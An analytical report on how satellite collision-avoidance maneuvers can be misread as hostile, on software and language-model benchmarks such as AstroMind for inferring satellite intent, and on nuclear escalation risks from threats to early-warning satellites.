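On 2 September 2019 ESA moved Aeolus, a satellite that measured winds, out of the way of a Starlink satellite launched that May. Mehlman, Janka and Sturza (2021) write that ESA maneuvered at the last minute after the other operator failed to respond. Janka was an executive at Viasat, a competitor of Starlink, and SpaceX's account is more favorable to the company. On 28 August the two operators had exchanged emails and agreed that neither needed to move, because the estimated probability of collision was about 1 in 50,000. New tracking data then raised the probability above 1 in 1,000, more than ten times ESA's threshold. SpaceX said that a bug in its on-call paging system had kept its staff from seeing the later messages.

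ESA treated this as a traffic problem and never suggested that the Starlink satellite was hostile. But in a standoff between two militaries, the same silence would have been harder to interpret, because the side waiting for a reply could not have told a broken pager from a refusal to answer.

In the second dispute, China complained to the United Nations in December 2021 that its space station, Tiangong, had twice maneuvered to avoid Starlink satellites that year (also described in Carnegie Endowment, 2023). Before the first pass, on 1 July, the Starlink satellite had descended over several weeks from about 555 km to about 382 km, near the station's altitude. Before the second, on 21 October, a different satellite was maneuvering continuously. China said that it did not know this satellite's maneuver strategy and could not easily estimate the error in its predicted position. Astronauts were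 aboard the station both times. China also reminded other governments that the Outer Space Treaty makes them responsible for what their companies do in space.

The United States replied in January 2022 that neither pass had met its criteria for an emergency warning, so it had not sent one. It added that it knew of no Chinese attempt to contact the US military or SpaceX before the complaint. China's foreign ministry answered that Chinese authorities had emailed the American side several times and received no reply. The public record doesn't show which side was right about the emails.

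Both governments may have assessed the danger correctly from the data they had. American controllers could use SpaceX's flight plans, while China had to allow for any maneuver the satellite might make. As in the worked example, the side with worse data could in good faith calculate a much higher probability of collision.

*Starlink Conjunction Avoidance with Crewed Space Stations*, which SpaceX published in April 2022, promises Tiangong and the International Space Station the same right of way. Starlink satellites plan their climbs and descents to stay out of a zone around each station that extends 5 km above and below, 40 km to each side, and 1,000 km ahead and behind. The memo doesn't mention the 2021 passes, but it explains why such a plan can fail. If a station climbs by 1 km without notice a week before a Starlink satellite reaches its altitude, the station will be more than 1,000 km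 from its predicted position when the satellite arrives. NASA gives SpaceX its planned burns in advance. For a station whose operator publishes no predictions, SpaceX extrapolates from public orbital data. In effect, China and SpaceX each complained that the other moved its spacecraft without saying where they were going.

Neither dispute involved anyone mistaking an automatic avoidance maneuver for an attack. ESA and China each moved their own spacecraft, and China complained about safety. The October pass most resembles such a mistake, because Chinese controllers saw a foreign satellite making burns they couldn't explain and had to assume it might come too close.

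### When two systems dodge at once

Suppose two satellites are due to arrive at the same moment at the point where their orbits cross. Either could avoid the collision by climbing slightly into a slower orbit and arriving later. If both delay their arrival by the same amount, they will still collide.

People who can talk to each other usually sort this out, but two automatic systems may not have time. Hejduk and colleagues note that a Starlink satellite typically burns within about five hours of finalizing its plan, while the Space Force compares flight plans only every eight hours, so another constellation's software might not learn of the burn until afterwards. Agreeing that one side will always dodge doesn't fully solve the problem, because the other side might make a routine burn to hold its position at the same time. Newman and Hejduk likewise warned in *Automating Maneuvers* (2024)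 that maneuvering without sharing the plan could cause a collision. Hejduk and colleagues compare the danger to the 2009 collision between an Iridium satellite and Cosmos 2251, but the comparison is loose because the Russian satellite had been dead for years and could not maneuver.

A fixed right of way works if one side is willing to keep to its planned path. NASA and SpaceX have an agreement under which SpaceX's satellites make all the avoidance maneuvers. NASA announces its maneuvers at least 24 hours ahead and then does not change them. For satellites passing through Starlink's orbits on their way up or down, SpaceX usually divides the responsibility by time, so the two operators don't need to talk each time. The passing satellite has the first chance to move, and if the risk is still too high shortly before the close approach, the Starlink satellite moves.

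Hejduk and colleagues designed a shared board for two constellations that avoid collisions quickly and automatically. Each operator submits its flight plans to a central computer, which compares them within a minute and posts every risky conjunction. Either operator can then mark a conjunction as "claimed", meaning that it will move its satellite, or "refused", meaning that it won't. An operator might refuse because its satellite has no thrusters or too little time left to move, so a refusal that sounds hostile may not be, and the other operator at least knows that it has to act. NASA and SpaceX planned to test the system for nine months in 2024 with NASA's four Starling satellites, while people monitored it and could stop it with kill switches.

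The designers considered letting the central computer assign responsibility, but rejected the idea because operators would have had to disclose proprietary details and countries were unlikely to accept a single authority. Instead, each country's regulator could audit what its own operators had done. Rivals might be able to use the scheme because it doesn't require them to accept a central authority's judgment. A Chinese operator could publish its satellites' paths, refuse every request to move and still make everyone safer. But publishing paths is the step a military operator is least willing to take.

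Aerospace Corporation (2023) examined the international rules for preventing collisions at sea as a possible basis for norms in space, because no country has sovereignty over the high seas or over orbit. Companies have also begun writing their own rules. In May, Amazon Leo, Eutelsat, Iridium and SpaceX put their names to Eutelsat's *Orbital Safety Best Practices for Satellite Operators* (2026). None of the four is Chinese or Russian, so their support does little for the pairs of operators most likely to distrust each other.

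### Could a dodge hide an approach?

A long approach would be very hard to disguise as collision avoidance. A burn of 1 cm/s made 12 hours ahead moves a satellite about 1.3 km along its orbit, which is more than enough for most avoidance maneuvers. Cosmos 2612 used roughly 180 m/s, which would require about 18,000 such burns. At the rate a second-generation Starlink satellite makes avoidance maneuvers, that would take nearly four centuries. Each burn is also far too small for matching orbital planes, because it can tilt an orbit by less than a ten-thousandth of a degree and Cosmos 2612 had to tilt its orbit by almost one degree.

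Observers can also check many burns against a list of conjunctions. *Starlink Constellation* (2026) did this for one group of satellites at 484 km and classified 79 percent of 11,535 detected movements as collision avoidance. It counted a movement as avoidance if the satellite had appeared in a report of a risky conjunction within a day of moving. Another 3 percent were new satellites getting into position, and the remaining 18 percent, about 2,000 movements, had no specific explanation. Some of the matches are probably coincidences, since these satellites have risky conjunctions so often. Even so, an analyst who knows the operator's threshold can explain most of the satellites' movements.

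Starlink also helps by publishing flight plans that cover 72 hours and updating them three times a day. Its *Space Safety Best Practices* advises all operators to include burns in their flight plans before carrying them out. Some burns may still appear in the public files only afterwards, because the satellites can change their plans between updates.

In *Proximity risks and policy gaps in the LEO constellation era* (2026), Du, Tian and Izhikevich searched public orbital data from 2020 to 2025 for suspicious approaches, meaning pairs of satellites that had similar orbital planes, came close to each other and stayed close. Buitrago Montenegro reports that they found "a small number of unexplained cases" involving satellites of different countries. Ordinary avoidance maneuvers would rarely meet these criteria, since they barely change the orbital plane and most conjunctions last only an instant.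 The result suggests that the growth in automatic burns has not created so many false alarms that real approaches can't be picked out. However, "unexplained" doesn't mean hostile, and the public catalog leaves out some military satellites. The search also relied on knowing whether two satellites stayed together, which someone watching live would not yet know.

Hiding the first step of an approach is much easier if the satellite is already in the right orbital plane. A burn of 10 cm/s changes its altitude by only about 180 m, but it then drifts about 26 km a day relative to its old position. It could cover 450 km, the distance at which Cosmos 2612 paused before its final approach, in 17 days. If the operator timed the burn to coincide with a real conjunction, it would look like an avoidance maneuver slightly larger than necessary, until the satellite failed to return to its slot. *PairWatch*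 (2026), which proposes software for detecting hostile approaches, describes a related problem in which an attacker waits at the distance that separates neighbors in a constellation, so an alarm based on distance alone either misses it or goes off for every pair of neighbors.

### Could an innocent dodge look like an attack?

An avoidance burn takes a satellite away from one object but can send it toward another. Hejduk and colleagues say that Starlink's avoidance maneuvers sometimes create a new risk beyond the 12 hours that the software checks, and that SpaceX accepts the need for a second maneuver. *Averting `Gravity'* (2026) cites a finding by Chen and colleagues that avoidance maneuvers can cascade through a constellation. A satellite avoiding debris could therefore put itself on course to pass very close to a foreign military satellite the next day. Until it burned again, trackers would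 see a deliberate maneuver followed by a predicted near miss, often at several kilometers per second, which is much what they would see if it were trying to ram the other satellite.

Something similar happened to a Starlink satellite in late 2025. According to Starlink, it was due to pass about 9,000 m from another operator's satellite. Five hours before the pass, the other satellite maneuvered without publishing a plan, and the predicted distance fell to about 60 m. SpaceX credits Stargaze with catching the change. The company presents the episode as a safety problem caused by an operator that did not share its plans, and it was probably nothing more. A military guarding a reconnaissance satellite during a war might have seen the same maneuver as a threat.

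*Every SpaceX Starlink satellite has to dodge a collision almost weekly* reports that Starlink satellites made more than 355,000 avoidance burns in the year to May 2026. There is no publicly known case of a government mistaking one for an attack. This is good evidence that the risk from any single burn is tiny in peacetime. It is weaker evidence that the total risk is small, because a year without such a mistake would not be very surprising even if the average were two or three a year. It is also weak evidence about the risk in a crisis, when observers expect an attack and are less willing to accept innocent explanations.

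Automatic collision avoidance has to continue during a crisis, when governments are most suspicious. If governments asked operators to switch it off, satellites could collide, and the debris could be mistaken for the result of an attack. *An Orbital House of Cards* (2025) estimates that if all satellites stopped maneuvering for 24 hours, there would be a 17 percent chance of a close approach that could lead to a collision. *Averting 'Gravity'* reports that the expected time to a collision without avoidance maneuvers fell from 164 days in 2018 to 5.5 days in 2025.

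### Commercial satellites with military customers

Military use gives governments more reason to suspect commercial constellations. Supercluster notes that many commercial systems in low Earth orbit, where Starlink and imaging fleets such as ICEYE's operate, have helped Ukraine defend itself against Russia. SpaceX also sells a government version of its network called Starshield. A Russian or Chinese officer therefore can't assume a purely civilian purpose when an American commercial satellite changes course, even if debris-avoidance software triggered the burn.

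The suspicion also affects how operators see approaches to their own satellites. A company whose images help an army has good reason to think the army's enemy might interfere with its satellites, so it may be less willing to treat an unexplained burn nearby as a traffic problem, especially after what happened to ICEYE-X36.

Operators can use published flight plans to see where other satellites will be, and publishing these plans does more than any other practice to prevent maneuvers from being misread. But an attacker could use the same plans, so a company with military customers might decide, or come under pressure, to publish less during a war. Its satellites would still dodge debris, and foreign observers would lose the easiest way to tell those burns from deliberate military maneuvers.

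## Can software tell what a satellite intends?

Most military operators do not publish flight plans, so the US Space Force wants software that can help explain why a satellite moved. In May 2026 Nick Hague, a Space Force general, said that space domain awareness is now "about understanding intent", including whether a satellite's maneuvers amount to a threat, according to Aerospace America's *Space Force seeks more innovations to characterize space threats, general says*. Earlier, Breaking Defense (2024) reported that the colonel who took over the service's tracking unit in 2023 had told developers to "detect the start of a kill chain", meaning the first step toward an attack.

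Judging a satellite's intent involves four tasks, each harder than the one before: detecting a maneuver, identifying the object that made it, predicting what that object will do next, and inferring why. Motion data can help a lot with the first three, but the fourth depends on facts that the motion may not reveal.

### Four tasks

Software reports a maneuver when a satellite's measured position differs from its predicted one by more than a set threshold. *AstroMind* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) notes that Kalman filters do this reliably but that sensor noise causes persistent false alarms. Lowering the threshold catches smaller burns but causes more false alarms.

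To work out which object caused an encounter, analysts have to examine both, as Buitrago Montenegro did for Cosmos 2612 by removing one satellite's maneuvers at a time. *PairWatch* shows how much a detector misses if it examines each satellite alone. Its main score is the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen real approach above a randomly chosen harmless case, so guessing would score 0.5. A standard single-satellite detector scored 0.23. The target of a real approach often does nothing unusual, so the detector ranked harmless satellites making routine burns higher. A detector that examines how two satellites move relative to each other scored 0.87.

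Software can predict a satellite's maneuvers from its past behavior or from what it is physically able to do. Aptima's *Probabilistic Satellite Maneuver Prediction*, a page from the software's developer, describes a program that learns a satellite's normal activity and flags departures from it. *Detecting Satellite Maneuver Intent Using Game Theory*, by He, Brown and colleagues, describes software that considers every burn a satellite could make within an assumed delta-v limit and finds the shortest time in which it could hit its neighbor. A sudden drop in that time triggers an alert. In a test on HTV-1, a Japanese cargo ship that delivered supplies to the International Space Station in 2009, the method correctly classified all of the ship's known maneuvers. The test shows that the method can recognize the steps of an approach, but a delivery and an attack have those steps in common.

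By 2022, researchers were trying to infer a satellite's purpose from its behavior. Maui Economic Development Board's *2022 AMOS Conference Proceedings* lists a paper by Thomas Kelecy of The Stratagem Group called "Predicted Intent Inferred from Real-time Rendezvous and Proximity Behavior". *PairWatch* found a case where behavior does not help. Two German radar satellites, TerraSAR-X and TanDEM-X, map the Earth while flying in a formation that brings them within about 120 meters of each other. None of the four neural-network detectors tested could reliably tell this formation from a real approach by a Russian inspector satellite, and all scored about 0.60. The study concludes that a better model would not fix this, because at the precision of public data the only difference is the purpose of the mission.

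One way around the problem is to use a measurable proxy for intent. *Hostile Intent Probability Engine* (Christopherson, Kardas and colleagues, 2026) combines the predicted distance between two satellites with what is known of the foreign satellite's capabilities. US Space Command has posted this student project, done with a software company, on its website. The basic concept the team chose draws a sphere around the protected satellite and classifies anything inside it as hostile. That rule is easy to explain, and operators can adjust the radius, but it would also classify a repair or cargo spacecraft inside the sphere as hostile. The project met its target of 80 percent precision in inferring intent, but the team had generated the test data itself.

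### How language models did on AstroMind

Large language models might do better because they can combine orbital data with text, such as news reports and statements by operators. Liu and colleagues built the AstroMind benchmark to test this. It has 133 scenarios and 399 questions, of which 66 are about intent, 241 require a numerical answer, such as the size of a burn, and 92 are about how serious a threat is.

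The researchers started each scenario with a simulated orbit and adjusted it until it matched real measurements from the ground. They then added errors of 1 to 10 meters in distance and 1 to 10 arcseconds in direction, and removed some observations to imitate bad weather and gaps in coverage. They also wrote fictional intelligence for the model to read alongside the data. It ranges from official announcements to social media rumors, and some of it is deliberately contradictory.

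The table gives Liu and colleagues' results for nine models. The number after each model's name is its size in billions of parameters (its adjustable values).

| Model | Intent correct | Threat correct | Median error in numerical answers | Numerical answers scored (of 241) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 (4) | 26% | 26% | 100% | 115 |
| Mistral-v0.1 (7) | 14% | 20% | 100% | 99 |
| Llama-3 (8) | 20% | 18% | 99% | 125 |
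| DeepSeek-R1 (8) | 50% | 50% | 100% | 5 |
| Qwen3 (8) | 38% | 45% | 5% | 85 |
| GPT-OSS (20) | 65% | 59% | 1% | 136 |
| Gemma-3 (27) | 57% | 47% | 85% | 135 |
| Qwen3 (32) | 68% | 49% | 0.5% | 111 |
| QwQ (32) | 56% | 67% | 0% | 60 |

The best model got about two thirds of the intent questions right. With so few questions, the margin of error is about 12 percentage points, so the ranking of the leading models is not very reliable. All nine are small models that anyone can download. Liu and colleagues chose them because current space-grade chips can run models of roughly 7 to 13 billion parameters, and they treated 32 billion as the practical limit. An operations center on the ground could use far larger models, which would probably score higher.

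The ways in which the models failed are more informative than the ranking:

- DeepSeek-R1 gave no answer to 300 of the 399 questions, because it used up its allotted text on reasoning before reaching a conclusion. Its 50 percent scores cover only the questions it answered.
- QwQ's median error of zero is misleading. It often repeated values that the scenario had supplied, and the scoring software could extract a number from only 60 of its 241 answers.
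- Even for GPT-OSS, the scoring software could use only 136 of the numerical answers.
- The quality of a model's reasoning did not reliably match its accuracy. GPT-OSS got the highest marks for logic and physics from the model that graded the explanations, yet it got about a third of the intent questions wrong. QwQ was best at assessing threats, with weaker explanations.

The larger Gemma model identified the right intent more than half the time, even though its typical estimate of a maneuver was off by 85 percent. Its answers may have depended mostly on the accompanying text and little on the orbits. If so, a false press release could cause an error more easily than a false maneuver could.

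Asking a model to list the constraints, plan, check its units and review the result helped some of the 8-billion-parameter models. It cut Qwen3's median numerical error from 5 to 1.6 percent but left its score for judging intent almost unchanged.

### What makes an answer about intent correct?

In the AstroMind benchmark, an answer is correct if it matches the label the researchers gave the scenario. They based their categories on military doctrine and more than 74 historical incidents, and tied each category to a distinct pattern of motion. This makes the answers possible to grade, but it removes much of the difficulty of judging intent. One sample question asks whether a satellite was most likely station-keeping, adjusting its timing along its orbit, approaching for a rendezvous or carrying out an anti-satellite attack. The first three options mainly describe motion, and only the fourth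 includes an intent to harm. But a satellite could also make a rendezvous approach in order to attack.

A high score would therefore show that a model can recognize the kinds of maneuver the researchers defined and weigh the evidence they supplied, which would be useful to an analyst. It would not show that the model can distinguish between two purposes that produce the same motion, as inspecting a satellite and preparing to attack it often do.

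The government that controls a real satellite may not have decided whether to attack with it, in which case there is no settled intention for software to detect. In a model by He and colleagues, a satellite is harmless until its government decides to go to war, at a time that even the satellite's controllers don't know in advance. The satellite's orbit need not change when that decision comes, and a correct classification of "harmless" on Monday could be dangerously out of date by Tuesday.

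Another problem with the threat questions is that their answers depend on politics as well as physics. The questions concern what one nation's maneuver implies for another nation's satellites, and American and Chinese analysts could reasonably disagree about the same approach. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that they have no scores from human experts, so it is unclear whether a trained analyst would score above or below two thirds.

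### OrbitGuard

OrbitGuard, a service from the Los Angeles company MSBAI, is closer to operational use. It watches the public catalog for maneuvers, unusual behavior and close approaches. In 2025 the company won an 18-month, $1.2 million US defense contract to develop it further (Oxford, 2025). OrbitGuard runs on GURU, a platform that MSBAI also uses for aircraft simulation and reactor design. A paper by MSBAI employees, *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026), reports that OrbitGuard's live feed processes more than 20,000 objects with a delay of about two minutes.

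The evidence is strongest for detecting maneuvers. MSBAI trained a neural network to predict how orbits change, without telling it which records contained maneuvers. In a plot of the network's internal representation of 14,710 objects, a straight line separated records with maneuvers from those without, scoring about 0.98 on the scale that *PairWatch* uses.

MSBAI trained another model entirely on simulations to sort maneuvers into types, so its value depends on how realistic the simulations are. MSBAI tested them by re-creating real maneuvers, 607 of which had enough tracking data for a comparison. For routine burns in LEO, the median error was under 2 km, close to the accuracy limit of the public data. But the simulator failed on about a third of maneuvers with several burns, compared with about one in 20 with a single burn. It is therefore least reliable for the kind of behavior that most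 worries governments, such as the series of burns Cosmos 2612 used to reach its target.

Other parts of the system are less mature. It scored 0.63 at predicting which conjunctions would be serious enough to trigger an emergency report, on a measure that penalizes both missed events and false alarms and where 1 is perfect. As of June 2026, the stage that scores risk was still being refined, and the stage that would merge all the evidence into one ranked list existed only as a design.

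To address intent, MSBAI simulates encounters in which software plays the attacker, sometimes deceptively, so that the purpose of every maneuver is known. Grosvenor and colleagues report that the best method brought simulated attackers within 1 km of their targets in 61 percent of cases. They give no score for recognizing intent.

GURU's central rule is that learned models may make proposals, but decisions must rest on validated physics. This is a sensible safeguard for close approaches because an orbital calculation can check whether two satellites will pass within 100 meters. But no calculation can check whether the approach is hostile, so a model that judged intent would lack the independent check on which the rest of the design relies. An operator must still approve any avoidance maneuver that OrbitGuard proposes.

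### Why most alarms would be false

Even a very accurate detector would raise mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. Suppose that one in 1,000 close approaches is hostile, and that software detects 95 percent of hostile approaches and wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless ones. On average it would flag 0.95 hostile approaches and about 10 harmless ones (1 percent of 999). The probability that an alert is right is

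0.95 / (0.95 + 9.99) ≈ 9%

The rates are illustrative, since nobody knows the real ones. For an alert to be right half the time, the software would have to flag fewer than one in 1,000 harmless approaches. Catching every attack would barely help, because almost all of the errors are false alarms.

The answer also depends heavily on how common attacks are:

| Share of approaches that are hostile | Probability that an alert is right |
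|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 100 | 49% |
| 1 in 20 | 83% |

An attack may be more likely in a crisis, and if so, an alert deserves more weight. But analysts have to estimate how much more likely an attack is. If they assume that one approach in 20 is hostile when the true figure is one in 1,000, they will believe an alert that is probably false.

Published test results can hide how much the reliability of an alert depends on how common real approaches are. *PairWatch* reports that 92 percent of its detector's alerts were right at a 1 percent false-alarm rate. The test had 11 real approaches and 82 harmless cases, so more than one case in ten was a real approach. If only one case in 1,000 were a real approach, about 9 percent of the alerts would be right at the same false-alarm rate.

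The study also reports a threshold that catches all 11 approaches with no false alarms, once the German formation is left out. This held in all 1,000 random resamplings of the test cases, but that adds no evidence, because if no harmless case scores above any real approach, resampling the same cases can't produce one that does. A detector with an actual false-alarm rate of 3.6 percent would still produce no false alarms in 82 harmless cases about one time in 20. At that rate, a full scan of low Earth orbit, covering about 60,000 pairs, would produce roughly 2,000 false alarms.

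### Learning without real attacks

Developers also lack examples of attacks, which are what they most want to detect. The 11 real approaches in the PairWatch test all involved Russian inspector satellites, and none was an attack. The researchers also tried one Chinese case, and the detector gave a high score when the satellite Shijian-21 approached a defunct satellite from China's BeiDou navigation system. They present this as evidence that the method works for other countries. But China was approaching its own satellite, so the high score also shows that the detector responds to close approaches whether or not they are hostile.

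Simulated attacks can make up for missing data on real ones, but software trained on them may learn the wrong patterns. One neural network in the test had the best overall score, 0.96, mainly because it had learned to tell two kinds of simulated data apart. Without that comparison, it ranked last among the neural networks. On real data, it confused inspector approaches with routine station-keeping at a rate that implies about one false alarm for every five routine burns. A system trained on simulated attacks could have the same flaw, and no one would find out until a real attack.

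### An opponent who knows the software

Satellite operators can also change their behavior to fool a classifier. In He and colleagues' game, the defender commits to a rule for raising an alert, and the attacker chooses the best response. The attacker has limited fuel, and the defender can stay on alert for only a limited time. The attacker can make an innocent-looking move that gives it a better chance to strike later. It can also provoke alerts long before it plans to attack, so that the defender wastes its time on alert or stops taking alerts seriously.

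The second tactic makes the base-rate problem worse. If an opponent added 20 harmless approaches designed to set off the alarm in the earlier example, only about 3 percent of alerts would be right. A satellite already in a matching orbit needs very little fuel to make such approaches.

Keeping the alert rule secret makes it harder to exploit, but a foreign operator with no hostile plans then can't know which maneuvers to avoid. AstroMind does not test deception that exploits such a rule, and Liu and colleagues list this among its limits.

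### Will analysts defer to the software?

Windu, a tool from the Australian company Saber Astronautics, automatically assesses launches, maneuvers and close approaches, and is already in operational use with the US Space Force. The company told Kuper (*Saber Astronautics AI ‘Digital Guardian’ cuts space threat analysis*) that assessing a single close approach used to take experts up to an hour and now takes under 60 seconds. The company has not given error rates.

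Saving that hour is useful when many satellites are maneuvering. But an analyst who receives a finished assessment mostly has to decide whether to disagree with it, rather than spend an hour forming their own view of the approach. People tend to accept automated advice even when other evidence contradicts it, a habit psychologists call automation bias. The pressure to accept the software's assessment could increase as the tools do more of the work. *Space Force opens secretive space tracking to commercial firms* reported that Sean Allen, who heads a Space Force software lab, wants to predict intent 10 or 100 times faster and have automated tools recommend what to do.

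CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, recommends explainable AI tools, which estimate how much each input contributed to a result. These could show an analyst, for example, that a high threat score came almost entirely from the satellite's nationality. Written explanations from a language model deserve less trust, since GPT-OSS produced the best-rated reasoning on AstroMind and was still often wrong. OrbitGuard repeats each detection about 30 times with slightly altered measurements and shows the operator how often the result changes. This exposes alerts that depend on measurement noise but not mistaken assumptions about purpose, because a harmless satellite that really is 1 km away will still be about 1 km away in every repetition.

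Frequent false alarms could also lead analysts to ignore alerts. An analyst who has checked 50 alerts and found only harmless satellites may dismiss the next one. The same team could ignore alerts in peacetime and trust them too readily in a crisis, when it has less time to check.

### Ruling threats out

Better tracking can also calm a crisis, and software may be more useful for this than for identifying attacks. In the base-rate example, an approach that triggers no alert has about a one in 20,000 chance of being hostile, compared with one in 1,000 for all approaches. This assumes that the opponent has not learned to avoid detection.

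Software can provide some reassurance without judging intent. Suppose a foreign satellite is 450 km behind another in the same low orbit and has at most 10 m/s of delta-v left. Using all of it in one burn would make the satellite drift at roughly three times that speed, or 30 m/s, so it would need about four hours to arrive. Controllers would know that it could not ram their satellite in the next hour. Software that updates this calculation for every nearby object could keep a worried commander from acting too early. It could also show that a satellite suspected of maneuvering had only been coasting, or that nothing was near a satellite when it suddenly failed.

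The calculation depends on an estimate of the other satellite's remaining fuel, which its operator is unlikely to disclose, and it covers only physical contact, not jamming or lasers. It is least reassuring when the other satellite is already within a kilometer, because a sudden burn would leave controllers very little time and they would again have to guess what its operators intended.

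## Why do threats to warning and communications satellites raise nuclear risk?

Misjudging an operator's intentions is most dangerous when the satellite at risk serves nuclear forces. Early-warning satellites detect missile launches by their heat, and a few communications satellites can carry a president's order to submarines, bombers and missile silos. Both are part of nuclear command, control and communications, the people, sensors and links that leaders use to learn of an attack and give orders to nuclear forces. A government that thinks it is about to lose these satellites may have only minutes to judge whether a nuclear attack will follow.

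### From a launch to a decision

A long-range missile's engines burn for roughly three to five minutes, and an infrared sensor in geosynchronous orbit can detect the exhaust. The sensor mainly detects wavelengths that water vapor absorbs. Vapor in the lower atmosphere blocks most of the sunlight reflected from below, so a rocket stands out once it has climbed above the clouds. The Pentagon estimated in December 2025 that China's warning satellites can detect a missile within 90 seconds of launch and get an alert to a command center within three to four minutes.

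Once the engines stop, the missile is much harder to see from GEO. Ground radars take over, but they have to wait until the missile rises above their horizon. A radar can see an object at height h out to a ground distance of

d = R arccos(R/(R + h))

where R is the Earth's radius (6,371 km). A missile flying 10,000 km on the most economical path takes about 32 minutes and peaks at about 1,300 km, where a radar could see it from about 3,800 km away. At that moment it is still 5,000 km from its target. A radar beside the target would first see it about 21 minutes after launch, with 11 minutes left. A radar 3,000 km closer to the launch site would see it after about 10 minutes, which is a good reason to put radars in places like Alaska and Greenland.

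| Minutes after launch | Step |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | A satellite detects the exhaust |
| 3–5 | The engines stop, and an alert reaches a command center |
| About 10 | A forward radar detects the missile |
| 12–15 | Officers assess the evidence and brief leaders |
| About 25 | Last chance to order missiles out of their silos before impact |
| 32 | Impact |

Under rough assumptions about how long the briefing and the final order take, a leader would have about ten minutes to decide. A missile fired from a submarine near the coast could arrive in 15 minutes or less, leaving almost no time to decide.

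The US military requires two different kinds of source to confirm an attack before it launches a retaliatory strike, a rule it calls "dual phenomenology", according to Jamestown Foundation's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*. In practice, these sources are mainly satellites and radar. Losing the satellites would remove one of the two and delay the first warning by about eight minutes.

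### Which satellites do this work?

The US launched its first Defense Support Program satellite in 1970 and eventually built 23. The last one went up in 2007 and failed the following year. *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites* (Albon, 2026) reported that the final two working satellites took part in U.S. Space Command's maneuvering exercise in early September 2026, after which the Space Force moved them to a graveyard orbit above GEO. Their retirement left no obvious gap because the newer Space-Based Infrared System satellites had already taken over most of their work.

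| Country | Early warning | Communications that may carry nuclear orders |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Space-Based Infrared System: six satellites in GEO, plus sensors on others in highly elliptical orbits | Advanced Extremely High Frequency: six satellites in GEO |
| Russia | Tundra satellites in highly elliptical orbits; six launched from 2015 to 2022 | Probably Meridian and Raduga satellites |
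| China | Huoyan-1 satellites in GEO, also known by the initials TJS | Undisclosed; probably some Zhongxing satellites |

A highly elliptical orbit extends far out over the northern hemisphere, so a satellite there can spend hours at a time observing the Arctic, which satellites in GEO cover poorly. The next generation of American warning satellites will include the Next-Generation Overhead Persistent Infrared satellites, in GEO and polar orbits, and many smaller ones in low and medium orbits.

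### Satellites with two jobs

Analysts call it entanglement when nuclear and conventional missions share satellites or networks. The Defense Support Program is an early example. The US built its satellites to warn of a Soviet nuclear attack, and in 1991 used them to detect Iraq's conventional missiles. The Advanced Extremely High Frequency satellites serve both conventional and nuclear forces. GPS satellites, which civilians use for navigation, also carry sensors that detect nuclear explosions.

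James Acton, a physicist at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, made the best-known argument that threats to warning and communications satellites raise nuclear risk. In *Escalation Through Entanglement* (2018), he argued that a country could attack such a satellite purely to win a conventional war and unintentionally convince its opponent that a nuclear attack was coming. He added that even limited strikes could weaken America's ability to monitor a nuclear attack. In *For Better or for Worse* (2019), he gave three reasons to expect the risk to grow: non-nuclear weapons can reach more of these systems, militaries plan to attack the networks behind an enemy's conventional forces, and the US cut back on spare nuclear communications after the Cold War to save money.

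*A Conflict in Space Could Go Nuclear. It Doesn’t Have To*, which the Washington nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative published in November 2026, revived an old concern about nuclear escalation. The concern had become more pressing after the US acknowledged having weapons in orbit. The essay stresses that shared networks make it harder to know which satellites a rival considers essential to its nuclear forces. An attacker might try to spare those satellites and still hit one by mistake.

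Misjudgments could lead to escalation in at least three ways.

### A conventional strike that blinds warning

In a war with the US over Taiwan, China might fire conventional missiles at American bases. US warning satellites would detect each launch and alert the missile defenses near those bases, so destroying or dazzling the satellites would help Chinese missiles get through. Washington might mistake this attack on regional defenses for an attempt to disable US homeland defenses ahead of a nuclear strike, a danger that *Reducing the Risks from Nuclear Entanglement* (Acton, Li and Zhao 2018) calls "misinterpreted warning".

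The US might escalate even if its leaders did not expect an immediate nuclear attack. American nuclear strategy includes "damage limitation", which means destroying as many enemy nuclear weapons as possible before they can be used against the US or its allies. This requires excellent sensors and communications, especially for finding mobile missiles. If the US were losing these systems, its leaders might think they had to act soon or give up the option. Acton calls this the "damage-limitation window".

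Acton thinks damage-limitation operations would almost certainly fail. But as Acton explains in a later preface, leaders might still be reluctant to give up the option, partly because they might not understand how poorly it would work. This source of nuclear risk may be weakening. According to the Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026), an American review of nuclear strategy may give damage limitation less weight without necessarily dropping it.

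The danger is different for Russia, whose leaders worry more about losing their nuclear forces in a first strike. Acton and colleagues think that if the US attacked Russian warning satellites, Moscow might begin the launch sequence for its missiles, so that it could fire them at very short notice if its radars then detected an attack or stopped working. Russian commanders could see this as a precaution, but American intelligence might interpret it as preparation for a nuclear launch.

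The US may also gain new reasons to attack Russian and Chinese warning satellites. Long-range hypersonic gliders fly too low for most warning radars to detect, so satellites are probably the best way to spot their launch. If the US uses conventionally armed gliders, the Russian and Chinese satellites become useful for conventional defense, and therefore tempting targets.

In May 2024 Ukrainian drones damaged a Russian early-warning radar at Armavir, and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. Attacks on nuclear warning systems are rare, but this one shows that they need not lead to nuclear use, which counts against the more alarming predictions. *Escalation Risks at the Space–Nuclear Nexus* (Raju and Wan 2024), a paper from the Stockholm peace institute SIPRI, describes similar restraint in 2023, when Ukraine struck bases that housed Russian strategic forces. These cases are weaker evidence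 about a war with the US because, as Raju and Wan also note, Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so Moscow had no reason to expect a nuclear strike from it.

### An approach that looks like preparation

A country might also react before anyone has attacked. Raju and Wan give the example of a satellite making an uncoordinated close approach to a rival's early-warning satellite. An attack on a warning system would probably look like the prelude to a nuclear first strike, so an approach that could be the start of such an attack raises some of the same fear.

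In January 2023, the US told a UN working group that states could view interference with warning or nuclear communications satellites "as a precursor to other, more escalatory activities". Approaches to less sensitive satellites already cause alarm. Germany's defense minister publicly warned in 2025 about two Russian satellites shadowing satellites that the German military uses, according to SIPRI's *Europe must prioritize consistency and de-escalation at the space–nuclear nexus* (2026).

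One foreign satellite approaching a warning satellite would still be weak evidence of an imminent first strike. A country that wanted to hide a large missile launch would need to blind several warning satellites at about the same time, because blinding only one would raise the alarm and leave the others working. Satellites in GEO have also inspected one another for years without causing a nuclear crisis. Several foreign satellites approaching several warning satellites at once would be much more worrying.

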